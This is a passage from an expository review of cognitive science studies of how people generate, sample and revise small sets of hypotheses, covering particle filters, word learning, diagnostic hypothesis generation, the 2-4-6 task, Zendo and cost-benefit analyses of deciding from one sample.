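With thousands of particles, the set closely approximates the posterior. With only a few, early examples can have lasting effects. For example, the learner who initially finds the powers of two one-tenth as likely as either the even numbers or the multiples of four will give the powers of two a posterior probability of 0.22 after seeing 16. If she draws four particles from this posterior, there is a 38% chance that none of them will be the powers of two. With twenty particles, the chance is below 1%. If the first example had been 2, it would have eliminated the multiples of four, and the chance with four particles would have been only 9%. If none of her particles is the powers of two, later examples cannot lead her to that rule unless step 4 brings it back, although they would eventually convince an ideal learner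 with the same prior.

Small sets of particles also make learning abrupt. Daw and Courville's *The pigeon as particle filter* discusses animals learning that a signal predicts an outcome. Individual animals learn suddenly, and their predictions keep fluctuating afterwards. Averaging across animals produces a smooth learning curve, like that of an ideal learner who gradually moves from prior to posterior.

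In 2017 Pratiksha Thaker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman used the number game to study anchoring, in which early examples dominate later judgments. They gave people the same seven numbers in one of two orders and, after each number, asked which others belonged to the concept:

- 31 early: 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 31 late: 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

Every number except 31 is a multiple of three. When 31 came second, people settled on something like "numbers around 30" and kept to it even as multiples of three accumulated. When 31 came sixth, they had already settled on multiples of three and disregarded 31. An ideal learner would reach the same conclusion from both orders, though what it concluded would depend on how readily it accepts that an example could be a mistake.

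A belief that the rule might change over time cannot explain the result. Someone who believed this would give recent examples more weight. In the early order, the last five numbers are all multiples of three, so she would move towards "multiples of three" as the rule. In the late order, she would take the 31 more seriously because it was recent. People erred in the opposite direction in both orders.

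Thaker and her colleagues also had some participants memorise three numbers while they did the task. This strengthened the anchoring in the late order and made almost no difference in the early one. The researchers reproduced the pattern by reducing their particle filter from 130 particles to 70. The result fits the idea that a distracted person has fewer hypotheses available when the 31 appears. Another possible explanation is that she puts less effort into finding a new rule once she has one that works.

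The particle counts don't measure how many hypotheses people hold, because what counts as "few" depends on how good the proposed hypotheses are. A filter that proposes mostly useless rules needs many particles to do as well as one that proposes sensible rules. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the same effects with 70 particles, or 20 under distraction, in a model that uses a language model to propose hypotheses. Either count could therefore fit people who hold three or four rules in mind.

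### Repairing one causal model

Neither win-stay, lose-sample nor a basic particle filter explains how a learner finds a better hypothesis when there are too many to list. The number of hypotheses can grow quickly, as it does for causal models of a device whose components can switch one another on. If each model is a set of arrows from causes to effects, with no loops, there are 25 possible models for three components, 543 for four and 29,281 for five.

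In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016) proposed that a learner keeps one causal model and repairs it a piece at a time. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who likened scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, replacing one beam while the others keep them afloat. Earlier experiments by Bramley and others had found that people stuck to their previous model even when the evidence favoured another, and that when they did change it, they mostly accommodated the latest test and neglected earlier ones. Both tendencies are hard to reconcile with an ideal learner. An ideal learner modified to forget and to favour its last answer could fit these judgments, but it would have to keep a weight for every possible model.

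The proposed learner keeps one model and a short record of recent tests. After each test, she does the following:

1. Add the result to the record.
2. Choose one pair of components and reconsider the connection between them. It can run in either direction or be absent, and she chooses according to how well each option explains the record, given the rest of her model.
3. Repeat this for a number of steps that varies around her personal average.
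4. Adopt the resulting model. If it differs from the old one, erase the record and start a new one.

The average number of steps controls how much her starting point matters. With very few steps she barely changes her old model, and with many she ends up close to an independent draw based on the recent tests. Her model is her only record of the older tests, which she has erased, so a moderate number of steps is a compromise between keeping that record and fitting the recent tests. Another parameter determines whether she sometimes accepts a worse connection, as a sampler does, or nearly always takes the best one. If she nearly always takes the best one, she usually finds a good model faster, but she can get stuck with a model that no single change improves.

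A small example shows how her path can affect the result. Let a component switch on by itself 10% of the time, and let each active cause have an independent 80% chance of switching on its effect. A component with k active causes is then on with probability

1 − 0.9 × 0.2ᵏ

This gives probabilities of 0.10 with no active cause, 0.82 with one and 0.964 with two. Suppose the device is really a chain in which x causes y and y causes z, and the learner has so far found only the first arrow. She switches on x, and y and z come on too. If she next considers x and z, an arrow between them makes the result about eight times as probable, so she will probably add it. An arrow from y to z then makes the result only 1.2 times as probable, because x already accounts for z in her model. If she had considered y and z first, she would probably have found the right chain and had little reason to add the extra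 arrow. Further tests can correct the mistake. For instance, if she switches on y alone, z will usually come on too, which is improbable under her current model.

People do add such extra arrows in chains. Bramley and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, a heuristic called simple endorsement. A learner who uses it switches on a component, draws an arrow from it to every component that comes on, and removes any arrow from it to a component that stays off. She doesn't consider whether an indirect route could explain the result, so she should keep adding extra arrows in chains. The heuristic also works poorly when components often switch on by themselves.

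Across three experiments, local repair, simple endorsement, and win-stay, lose-sample all predicted individuals' judgments much better than the ideal learner did. Local repair fitted best overall, but people varied considerably, and simple endorsement was a strong competitor. All three accounts assume that people start from a single current model, so that assumption is better supported than any particular way of revising the model. Local repair's success also shows that a learner can do fairly well without the complete record of evidence that win-stay, lose-sample requires.

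### Learning words across scenes

The dispute over how much people retain has been most direct in research on word learning. Someone who hears an unfamiliar word while looking at several unfamiliar objects cannot tell which one it names. If she hears the word again with a different set of objects, she can work out its meaning by remembering which of them was also there the first time. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

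In 2007 Chen Yu and Linda Smith showed that adults can learn many words at once from scenes that don't indicate which word goes with which object. Each scene presented two, three or four novel objects and the same number of made-up words. There were 18 words, and each occurred six times. At the end, people chose the object for each word from four options. On average they got about 16 of the 18 words right after scenes with two objects, 13 after scenes with three and 10 after scenes with four. Guessing would have given 4.5. Yu and Smith concluded that people keep track of how often each word and object occur together.

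A learner who remembered only one guess per word could do just as well. Suppose she keeps her guess as long as the object she guessed is present when she hears the word, and otherwise picks any object in the current scene. If she never forgets a guess and the other objects vary at random, she will end with about 18, 16 and 14 correct guesses in the three conditions, more than people did. With some forgetting, her scores could fall to theirs. So we can't tell from final scores whether people track many meanings or one.

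John Trueswell and several colleagues tested the second possibility, which they called "propose but verify", in 2013. They played one made-up word at a time, showed five objects, and asked people to click on the one they thought the word named. Each of the 12 words came up five times, always with its correct object present. People who had guessed wrongly the last time they heard a word chose correctly only about 20% of the time, which is the rate for guessing among five objects. Any memory of the correct object should have helped them, since it had been on the screen that last time too. After a correct guess, people did much better. The researchers also recorded eye movements, and argued that these too showed no memory of the alternatives. They reached the same conclusion from experiments with fewer objects in each scene.

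This result is evidence against both win-stay, lose-sample and detailed tracking. A learner who redraws from the full posterior would use the earlier scene. Since the correct object would usually be the only one present both times, she should succeed far more often than one time in five. A learner who fails in this experiment resembles the forgetful learner of the 1960s, except that she chooses from the objects in front of her. The results probably differ from Bonawitz's in part because the earlier evidence remained visible in those experiments, while here people had to remember it.

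A smooth average learning curve would be consistent with people using only a few hypotheses. If people guess at random among five objects until they are right, and never forget a correct guess, the proportion who are right rises from 20% to 36%, 49%, 59% and 67% over five scenes. Yet each person goes from guessing to knowing the answer in one step, as in the animal data that Daw and Courville describe.

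However, chance performance after a mistake doesn't prove that people always discard the alternatives. People make more mistakes on words they remember badly, so looking only at mistakes selects the cases where memory was weakest. The task was also demanding, because it rotated through 12 words and showed five objects each time, so people had to remember many objects across many scenes.

Daniel Yurovsky and Michael Frank varied both of these demands in large online experiments in 2015. A participant heard a new word, saw two, three, four or eight objects and chose one. She heard the word again on the next trial or after one, three or seven other trials. This time, the new objects were shown with either the object she had chosen before or one she had rejected. The experimenters decided which of these she saw regardless of her choice, so the design avoids selecting badly remembered words.

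People recognised their own choice much more reliably than a rejected object. But they also picked out the rejected object more often than chance, which they could not have done if they had stored only one guess. Their advantage over chance shrank as the number of objects and the delay increased. Yurovsky and Frank explained both findings with a model in which a learner gives much of her attention to her chosen object and divides the rest among the others, and in which all these memories fade. If she gave 60% to her choice, a single alternative would get 40%, while each of seven alternatives would get less than 6%. Trueswell's experiment used large displays and long gaps, the conditions in which this model predicts the weakest memory of the alternatives.

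Other results also suggest that people retain some information. In 2014 Yurovsky and colleagues gave people two rounds of scenes, and the second round included words that each person had failed to learn in the first. People learned these words faster than they would have if they had retained nothing from the first round, and their partial knowledge also helped them learn new words. A learner who remembered only wrong guesses would not have had these advantages.

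How much people retain depends on both their uncertainty and how much they have to remember. In 2017 Kyle MacDonald, Yurovsky and Frank added a speaker who looked at one of the objects. People then remembered less about the other objects, but they retained more when the speaker's gaze was unreliable. In the same year, Jon Stevens and colleagues, including Trueswell, published a compromise model called Pursuit. Its learner stores several hypotheses about a word's meaning, each with its own strength, but tests only the strongest against each new scene. If that hypothesis fails, the learner weakens it and adds a meaning from the scene. A rejected meaning stays in memory and can become the strongest again.

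## Studies that ask people to state their hypotheses

In the word-learning experiments, every possible meaning was on the screen, so learners never had to think of one. A mechanic facing a car that won't start has to think of the possible faults herself, and the obvious way to find out which ones occur to her is to ask.

### Short lists and high confidence

Mehle, in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, gave written descriptions of faulty cars to professional mechanics and to students who knew something about cars, and asked them to think aloud about the cause. Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) give the counts in *Hypothesis Generation*, their report on three years of such experiments. The students named an average of 3.43 possible causes per car, and the mechanics 3.36. Everyone's lists combined contained 17.8 causes per car, and Mehle estimated that about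 21.5 were logically possible, so the average person named roughly one in six of the possible causes.

A short list does no harm if the missing causes are far-fetched, and Mehle could not tell how plausible they were. But he could check people's confidence, because each person estimated the probability that their list included the true cause. Only one cause can be true, so the probabilities of all the causes should add up to 1. When Mehle took everyone's estimates at face value and spread them over the pooled causes, the total was 5.04.

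Another task allowed a more exact test because Gettys and his colleagues could calculate the right probabilities. They used 166,858 enrolment records from their university to work out how likely a student was to have each major, given some courses the student had taken. They then asked people to list the plausible majors and leave out any with a probability below 2%. A perfect list would have contained the true major 89% of the time. Students' lists contained it 48% of the time, and professional curriculum advisers' lists 51%. Both groups added majors after seeing suggestions that a computer had compiled from other people's associations, which raised the figures to 57% and 60%. So people could recognise some good hypotheses they had not thought of.

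The experts' small advantage is less surprising given that the researchers chose problems that students could also attempt, which excluded those where specialist knowledge matters most.

People also miss different hypotheses. In a similar experiment, one person's list had a 34% chance of containing the true major, and the combined lists of four people working alone had a 54% chance. Four people working together reached only 43%. A group average can therefore reflect hypotheses that most of the group never considered.

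Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka (1978) found that physicians also consider few hypotheses at once. They watched physicians examine actors who played patients, and had them explain their thinking. The physicians formed their first hypotheses within minutes and usually considered about four or five at a time, seldom more than seven. Those whom colleagues judged outstanding did not consider more at a time than the rest. But these counts cover only hypotheses held at one time, and a physician may think of many more over a whole examination.

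An experiment by Gettys and Fisher (1979) suggests why lists stay short. People looked for new hypotheses mostly when new evidence contradicted the ones they had, and they added a new one only if it could compete with the best of those. Gettys and Fisher described this as a search for "leading contenders". On this account, people thought of some of the missing hypotheses but judged them too weak to mention.

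### What a list leaves out, and what asking adds

Gettys and his colleagues found a way to count some of these unreported thoughts. They asked people for a hypothesis that fitted a set of clues, then immediately showed them other people's hypotheses that did not fit and asked which of these they had thought of. By this measure, people had thought of 1.83 hypotheses that did not fit before the first one that did, so someone who states a single hypothesis has typically considered nearly three. People might have ticked extra hypotheses to please the experimenters, though the design included a control for this.

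Rejected hypotheses of this kind may have no further influence, but other unstated hypotheses do affect later responses. For example, people in Yurovsky and Frank's word-learning experiments later recognised an object they had not chosen earlier.

Asking people to list hypotheses can also change how they judge probabilities. In another of the experiments with majors, people judged the probability of a few listed majors against "all other" majors, and rated the listed ones much too high. The error shrank when the experimenters first asked them to name some of the other majors. This supports the idea that people are overconfident because they forget the alternatives.

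Even one suggestion can influence which hypotheses people think of. In another experiment, people tried to identify a place that had unusual smells, business hours and visitors who stayed only briefly. Those who had heard "bakery" as a possibility tended to propose restaurants and flower shops, while those who had heard "dump" were more likely to propose chemical plants and public toilets. When the experimenters asked for a hypothesis that fitted the facts "for another reason", people who found one showed almost no bias.

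The number of hypotheses people state therefore depends on the task and on how they are asked. It also varies a good deal between people, and the review in *Option generation in decision making* links this variation more to general fluency with ideas than to expertise. The evidence that people's lists are incomplete is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

### Hypotheses from memory

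Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, turned these findings into a process model called HyGene. It works roughly as follows for a physician:

1. The symptoms bring to mind similar cases from the past.
2. Those cases suggest diseases, which come up one at a time, common ones more often.
3. A disease joins the working set if it has more support than the weakest member. Working memory limits the size of the set.
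4. After several failures to add anything, the search stops. The judged probability of a disease is its support divided by the total support of the set.

The last step produces overconfidence even if the person makes no other error. Suppose three diseases have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and ten others have 0.04 each. A physician who thinks of only the first three will give the most likely one a probability of 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, instead of 0.30.

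The model also explains why people often judge a category less probable than its members taken together, an effect called subadditivity. "A stomach disease" may not bring food poisoning to mind, whereas a question about food poisoning obviously does. Forgetting is not the only possible cause, however. Zhu and colleagues show that subadditivity can also arise if people know their mental samples are small and so shift every estimate towards one half. With N samples and a shift of strength α, an event of probability p receives an average estimate of

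(N × p + α) / (N + 2α)

With N = 8 and α = 1, four diseases with a probability of 0.10 each get estimates of 0.18, which add up to 0.72. The four together have a probability of 0.40 and get an estimate of 0.42. The separate estimates therefore add up to more than the joint estimate even though nobody has forgotten a disease. This happens when people judge the members of a set in separate questions, so a cleaner test of forgetting would be to name a few members within a single question.

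### A short random walk

For some questions of this kind, naming members of a category instead lowers its judged probability. HyGene cannot explain this, since a reminder can only add to a category's support. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) offer an account of both effects in *Where do hypotheses come from?* They also object that memory alone cannot supply hypotheses a person has never encountered. For example, eight diseases can occur in 256 combinations, and no physician has seen them all.

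In their model a person wanders through the hypothesis space:

1. Start from a hypothesis that the question mentions. If it mentions none, draw one according to the prior.
2. Think of another hypothesis.
3. Move to it if it is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, move with a chance equal to the ratio of their probabilities, and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat for a limited number of steps. The judged probability of a category is the share of steps spent inside it.

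A learner who moves between hypotheses by comparing two at a time doesn't need to compute the sum over all hypotheses that Bayes' rule requires. Over many steps, the share of time she spends on each hypothesis matches its posterior probability, but over a few steps it also depends on which hypothesis she started with.

Suppose a patient's symptoms leave four possibilities: food poisoning (45%), stomach cancer (5%) and two lung diseases (25% each). The probability of a stomach disease is therefore 50%. At each step, the walker considers one of the other three diseases at random. If she starts at food poisoning, every alternative is less probable, so she often stays, and her chance of moving to a lung disease on the first step is 37%. If she starts at stomach cancer, every alternative is more probable, so she always moves, and her chance of moving to a lung disease is two in three.

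If she stops after five entries, counting the starting point and any repeats, her average estimate for "a stomach disease" is 63% when the question mentions food poisoning and 56% when it mentions stomach cancer. It is 60% when the question mentions neither and she is equally likely to start from either. A typical example, meaning one that is probable given the evidence, raises the estimate because she tends to stay in the category after it, and an atypical one lowers the estimate because she tends to leave. After fifty entries, the three estimates are less than one percentage point apart.

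Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with everyday scenes. They told people that a scene contained, for example, a table, and asked how likely it was that the scene also contained an object whose name starts with C. Some people saw only that question. Others saw a logically equivalent version that began with typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object") or atypical ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe).

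| Experiment | People | Conditions | Typical examples | Atypical examples | Best-fitting number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 20 seconds to answer | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 230 |
| 2 | 180 | Same examples with different visible objects | No detectable effect | Lowered estimates | 230 |
| 3 | 62 | 5 seconds to answer | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 170 |
| 4 | 69 | Three digits to remember | Raised estimates | Lowered estimates | 110 |

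The second experiment shows that the lowering effect depends on the evidence. The examples "a cup, a coffee maker" lowered estimates when the visible object was a road but not when it was a sink, so the effect was not simply due to the examples being odd. The raising effect is less reliable. It did not appear in this experiment, and in an earlier study by Steven Sloman and colleagues it depended on a single item, which gave "staple gun" as an example of a gun sold in hardware shops.

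Shorter walks should strengthen both effects, but this prediction held only in part. In the third experiment, the raising effect was larger in quick answers than in slow ones, but the lowering effect was not. Having to remember digits strengthened only the lowering effect.

The fitted numbers of steps are hard to take literally, because 170 steps in five seconds is at least 34 a second, far faster than anyone could deliberately consider objects. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that many steps are repeats, so the number of distinct hypotheses is much smaller. But the fit also had a second parameter, the number of hidden objects people imagine in the scene. That number fell from six to three to two across the experiments, so the falling step counts are consistent with shorter walks but don't measure them.

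The walk between hypotheses is inferred from probability judgments, because nobody in these experiments reported what came to mind. Alternatively, a person who reads "a cannon, a cow, a canoe" might take it as a hint that the question concerns unusual objects. Asking people to list their thoughts after each version would help to separate the two explanations.

The model predicts that people will be less sure of hypotheses they produce themselves than of hypotheses they are given, because they consider alternatives while producing them. Derek Koehler found this in 1994, but an older result is awkward for the model. Gettys and his colleagues had found that people who generated the candidate majors themselves were more overconfident than people who received a list. They suggested that people who had named their best candidates had few left to imagine as alternatives.

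### The 2-4-6 task

When the hypotheses are rules, people can write down a guess and then test it. In a task Peter Wason published in 1960, students learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They proposed further sets of three, heard whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt sure. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Of the 29 students, 6 got it right the first time they announced a rule. Many tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and announced something like "even numbers going up by two".

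Wason saw this as a failure to look for evidence against one's own hypothesis, but the starting example is also partly responsible. Among the numbers up to 100, there are 161,700 increasing sets of three, and only 48 of them consist of consecutive even numbers. A learner who treats 2, 4, 6 as a random draw from the sets that fit the rule should therefore favour "consecutive even numbers" over "increasing numbers" by about 3,400 to 1, before taking the prior into account. Both rules also predict that 8, 10, 12 will fit, so testing it leaves the odds unchanged. An ideal learner who made the same assumption and chose the same tests would make the same mistake.

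Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit is often sensible. Suppose a rule accepts ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner's hypothesis also contains ten, five of them correct. Testing a number inside her hypothesis will expose the error half the time, while testing one outside it will do so in only 5 cases out of 90, or about 6%. Wason's task reverses this advantage because the students' guess lies entirely inside the true rule, so no test of a case that fits the guess can show that it is wrong.

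Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories and the positive test strategy*, extended the argument to learners who have no list of the possible rules. They showed that testing cases the learner expects to fit the rule is close to the best strategy as long as each possible rule applies to fewer than half of all cases. Most everyday categories, such as "dog", meet this condition.

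In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues presented the same task as a search for two rules, one for sets called DAX and another for all the remaining sets, called MED. About 60% of students then got the rule "increasing numbers" right at the first attempt, so students' failure on the original version doesn't mean that the rule was too hard to think of. Having to think up hypotheses changes how people test them. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to generate them.

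### Building rules from a scene

The game Zendo allows a much richer set of rules. In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues had 30 people play a computer version with cones of different sizes, colours and positions. For each of ten hidden rules, such as "there's a red" or "a blue touches a red", players saw one scene that followed the rule, built and tested seven of their own, and then judged which of eight new scenes followed it. They classified 66% of these correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

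Bramley and colleagues compared two ways of generating rules. The first builds rules from a grammar, as the Rational Rules model does, and then checks them against the scenes. This is wasteful because about 20% of the rules were true of every scene and 15% were true of none. The second starts from a scene that fits the rule being learned. It picks a cone in that scene and one of its features ("blue"), sometimes adds another ("blue and small"), and then chooses a quantity that makes the statement true of the scene ("exactly one"). Every rule generated this way fits at least one example, so a learner who can consider only ten or a hundred rules wastes fewer of them.

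Overall, the scene-based model predicted people's choices better than the grammar did. It best described 10 players and the grammar best described 3, but random choice best described the other 17. The players also wrote down their guesses, which Bramley and colleagues did not analyse. Their evidence that people build rules from scenes therefore comes from the players' choices and is only moderately strong.

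*Active inductive inference in children and adults* (Bramley and Xu, 2023) compares the rules stated by 54 children, aged about nine on average, with those stated by 50 adults. The children built more elaborate test scenes and stated considerably more complex rules. Their guesses were also more varied, but they discovered simple rules less reliably. Bramley and Xu attribute this to a less finely tuned way of constructing hypotheses, and think that both groups combine symbolic thinking with exploration of patterns in the scenes. The variety is across the children as a group, so it doesn't show that each child considered more rules than an adult did.

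Adults miss rules too. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), which uses three-dimensional pieces, ten people attempted six rules. All ten found one of the rules, but only five found each of the two hardest. A player who misses a rule may never have thought of it, or may have thought of it and wrongly rejected it. To distinguish these two kinds of failure, an experimenter would have to ask for the player's current rules after every scene, which might prompt rules the player would not otherwise have considered. Human data from Zendo have also been used to test computer models, including the one in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024).

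## Cost-benefit analysis of deciding from one or a few samples

In *One and Done?*, Vul and colleagues ask how many posterior samples a person should draw before deciding, if each sample takes time. They argue that a person with limited time can do best by answering from one hypothesis, even if she could consider several. Their analysis concerns what is rational, so it is not evidence that people actually reason this way. They offer it to explain why individuals' answers vary so much around an average that is close to ideal.

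### Accuracy of a majority vote

One of their examples is a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. Let p be the posterior probability that the bridge is faster, and suppose that p is above one half. A driver who knew p would always take the bridge, and would be right with probability p. A driver who samples imagines k possible states of the traffic, each drawn from the posterior, and takes the route that is faster in most of them. For odd k, the probability that most of her samples favour the bridge is

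q = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

The sum runs over every majority j, from (k + 1)/2 to k, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j samples out of k. The driver is right if she takes the bridge and it is faster, or if she takes the tunnel and that is faster:

accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

At p = 0.7, one sample gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Three samples give 0.61, five give 0.63, and the full posterior gives 0.70. Guessing gives 0.50, so one sample gives only 40% of the possible improvement over guessing. Extra samples are most useful at intermediate values of p like this one. If p is close to one half, even knowing it exactly barely improves accuracy, and if p is close to 1, the first sample almost always indicates the right route.

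The driver doesn't know p, so Vul and colleagues average over all its possible values, treating them as equally likely. The average has a simple form. Before she samples, every possible count of samples for the bridge, from 0 to k, is equally likely. If m of the k samples favour a route, the probability that this route is faster is (m + 1)/(k + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. For odd k, the winning route has (3k + 1)/4 samples on average, so

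average accuracy = [(3k + 1)/4 + 1] / (k + 2) = 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2))

The ideal learner averages 0.75, compared with 0.667 for one sample, 0.70 for three, and 0.714 for five. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. A second sample adds nothing on average, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

### The cost of time

Each sample also delays the next decision. If drawing a sample takes one unit of time and acting on a decision takes R units, a person who draws k samples spends R + k units on each decision. She should choose the k that maximizes her average reward per unit of time.

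When R = 1, she should not sample at all. If an action and a sample each take one second and a correct choice pays a dollar, 100 seconds of guessing earn about $50. With one sample per decision, she has time for only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

If mistakes cost nothing, one sample beats guessing when

(2/3)/(R + 1) > (1/2)/R

which holds when R is above 3. If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns, guessing is worth nothing on average, one sample is worth 1/3 per decision, and three are worth 0.4. Three samples then beat one when 0.4/(R + 3) exceeds (1/3)/(R + 1), which requires R above 9. With this symmetric pay-off, k + 2 samples overtake k when R passes (k + 2)², so the best number is roughly the square root of R.

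| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Best choice if mistakes cost nothing | Best choice with symmetric pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | R below 3 | Never |
| 1 | 0.667 | R from 3 to 39 | R below 9 |
| 3 | 0.700 | R from 39 to 95 | R from 9 to 25 |
| 5 | 0.714 | R from 95 to 175 | R from 25 to 49 |
| 7 | 0.722 | R from 175 to 279 | R from 49 to 81 |

Vul and colleagues give the first two thresholds as 2 and 10. Their 10 is close to the exact value of 9, but their 2 seems too low, because at R = 2 guessing yields more per unit of time (0.25) than taking one sample (0.22). This discrepancy in the thresholds hardly affects their argument, which depends on one sample being best over a wide range.

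They think a ratio near 10 is reasonable for most experiments, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. They call this speculation. At R = 10 with symmetric pay-offs, drawing three samples earns only 1.5% more than drawing one, so a person who always drew one would lose very little.

The assumption that all values of p are equally likely has a larger effect. If p were 0.7 in every decision, with the same ratio and pay-offs, five samples would be best and would earn about 24% more than one. The argument also requires saved time to have value. A driver who decides quickly has more time for other things, but a participant with a fixed list of questions cannot earn more by hurrying and benefits only if she values finishing early.

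### Flexible stopping, more options and continuous answers

Fixing the number of samples in advance is wasteful. If someone plans to draw five and the first three agree, the last two cannot change her decision. Vul and colleagues therefore tried two policies in which a person stops sampling once an option either leads by a set number of samples or has received a set number. Both policies earned slightly more than a fixed number when samples took little time, but the best average number of samples hardly changed. When mistakes carried no penalty, that average stayed at or below about one for ratios under 25.

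They also considered choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, only one of which is correct. One sample remained the best policy over a wide range of costs, but the best number rose faster as the cost per sample fell, reaching 75 in the range they tested. A single sample is also less adequate with this many options. If all ways of dividing the probability among N options are equally likely, a decision from one sample is right 2/(N + 1) of the time. With 32 options this is about 6%, compared with 13% for the ideal learner and 3% for guessing.

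In Vul and colleagues' analysis of many options, the best number of samples for a given sampling cost grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy falls as options are added. They had not built this result into the analysis. People's response times and accuracy follow the same pattern when nobody tells them how accurate to be. The logarithmic growth in response times is known as the Hick–Hyman law. Other models predict it too, but usually by assuming that people aim for a fixed level of accuracy.

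For continuous answers, such as where to throw a ball of paper, a person averages her samples and gets a larger reward the closer she lands to the target. Vul and colleagues conclude that careful thought is worthwhile only at intermediate difficulty. Aiming carefully is pointless if the bin is directly under one's hand, or if it is on the pavement below the Empire State Building. For a bin across the room, the best number of samples can reach about 70 when each sample takes very little time.

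The case of the distant bin is less clear than they suggest. When the posterior is bell-shaped and much wider than the target, averaging many samples instead of using one raises the expected reward by about 41%. The absolute gain is tiny because the expected reward is tiny, but someone maximising her earnings per unit of time should care about the proportional gain. Taking many samples can therefore be worthwhile even when the task is very hard, if each sample takes little time.

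### One rule for many answers

In experiments on rule-based categories, a person can use one rule to classify many objects, which raises the optimal number of samples in this analysis. If a person uses the same k rules for n decisions, the effort of finding them is spread over all n, so the effective ratio becomes n × R.

If R = 10 and the pay-offs are symmetric, a person who classifies seven new items, as in the 5-4 problem, should consult seven rules instead of three. A student who classifies 128 amoeba-like creatures should consult about 35. The answer patterns suggest that people consult far fewer. People may sample less than they should, or thinking of a rule may take much longer than giving an answer. If finding one rule takes as long as classifying ten objects, R is only 0.1 and one rule is best even for 80 objects. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure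 how long it takes to find a rule.

Vul and colleagues acknowledge that reusing samples gives people a reason to draw more of them, and makes the samples harder to count. They asked people for several guesses about the prices of products such as diamond rings. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while the spread across people was closer to that of real prices. People may have reused a few remembered prices, or each person may have had mistaken beliefs about the market. Vul and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because people with a smaller memory span give less similar second guesses, as expected if the similarity comes from remembering earlier samples.

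They do not extend the argument to all judgments. They think people use the whole posterior, or many more samples, when they rate how likely a conclusion is, and that perception and movement are often close to ideal.

### Higher stakes in 25 experiments

If people choose how much to think, they should think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 studies of probability matching from a review by Nir Vulkan. In these studies, people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will occur. According to the sampling account, people match probabilities when they decide from one sample.

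They defined the stakes as the extra money a person would earn by always choosing the likelier outcome instead of matching. If a correct prediction pays u₊ and a wrong one pays u₋, this comes to

stakes = (1 − p) × (2p − 1) × (u₊ − u₋)

If p = 0.7 and a correct prediction pays ten cents and a wrong one nothing, the stakes are 1.2 cents per prediction. They estimated the number of samples by comparing the odds that people choose the likelier outcome with the odds that it is correct. Someone who chooses it 70% of the time is matching, which counts as one sample. Someone who chooses it 84% of the time behaves as if she samples until one outcome leads by two, which takes about 3.4 samples on average.

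Studies with higher stakes had a larger effective number of samples. The correlation between the logarithms of the stakes and the effective number of samples was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is moderate evidence that people come closer to the best strategy when the stakes are higher, but weaker evidence that they do so by drawing more samples.

The stakes and the number of samples both depend on p. For the same payment, the stakes are highest at p = 0.75 and fall on either side. The same preference for the likelier outcome, measured by the odds, also gives different numbers of samples, for example 3.8 at p = 0.6 and 2.4 at p = 0.9. Part of the correlation could therefore come from the mix of probabilities in the 25 studies, although that mix could also have hidden part of a real effect.

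The better-paid studies may also have trained people longer. A 2002 experiment by David Shanks and colleagues found that people tend towards the best strategy when they get more training as well as more reward. A well-paid participant might also work out that always choosing the likelier outcome wins most often. She would then appear to be drawing many samples when she had actually stopped sampling.

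The prediction that higher stakes call for more samples also requires some cost that does not rise with the pay, such as mental effort or time the person could spend elsewhere. The time costs used so far do rise with the pay, so if every payment in an experiment is ten times larger, every policy earns ten times as much and the best number of samples stays the same. An experiment that varied the payment while keeping p and the amount of training fixed would be a much better test.

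### Where the samples come from

The analysis assumes that a person can draw exact, independent samples from the posterior. This is easy with three colours to choose from, but hard with many hypotheses. Ten objects can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and a person who considered every grouping before drawing one would save no effort by sampling.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximating a Bayesian calculation can be just as hard as doing it exactly. This was an objection to Bayesians' frequent reply that the mind only approximates the calculation. Their example is finding the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a realistic time. It is also NP-hard to find a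 combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or even one whose probability exceeds some fixed level, however low.

These results concern the search for a probable explanation, not sampling. But Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that approximating posterior probabilities by sampling is also intractable in general. Still, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under standard assumptions, some distributions can be sampled efficiently even though their probabilities cannot be computed efficiently.

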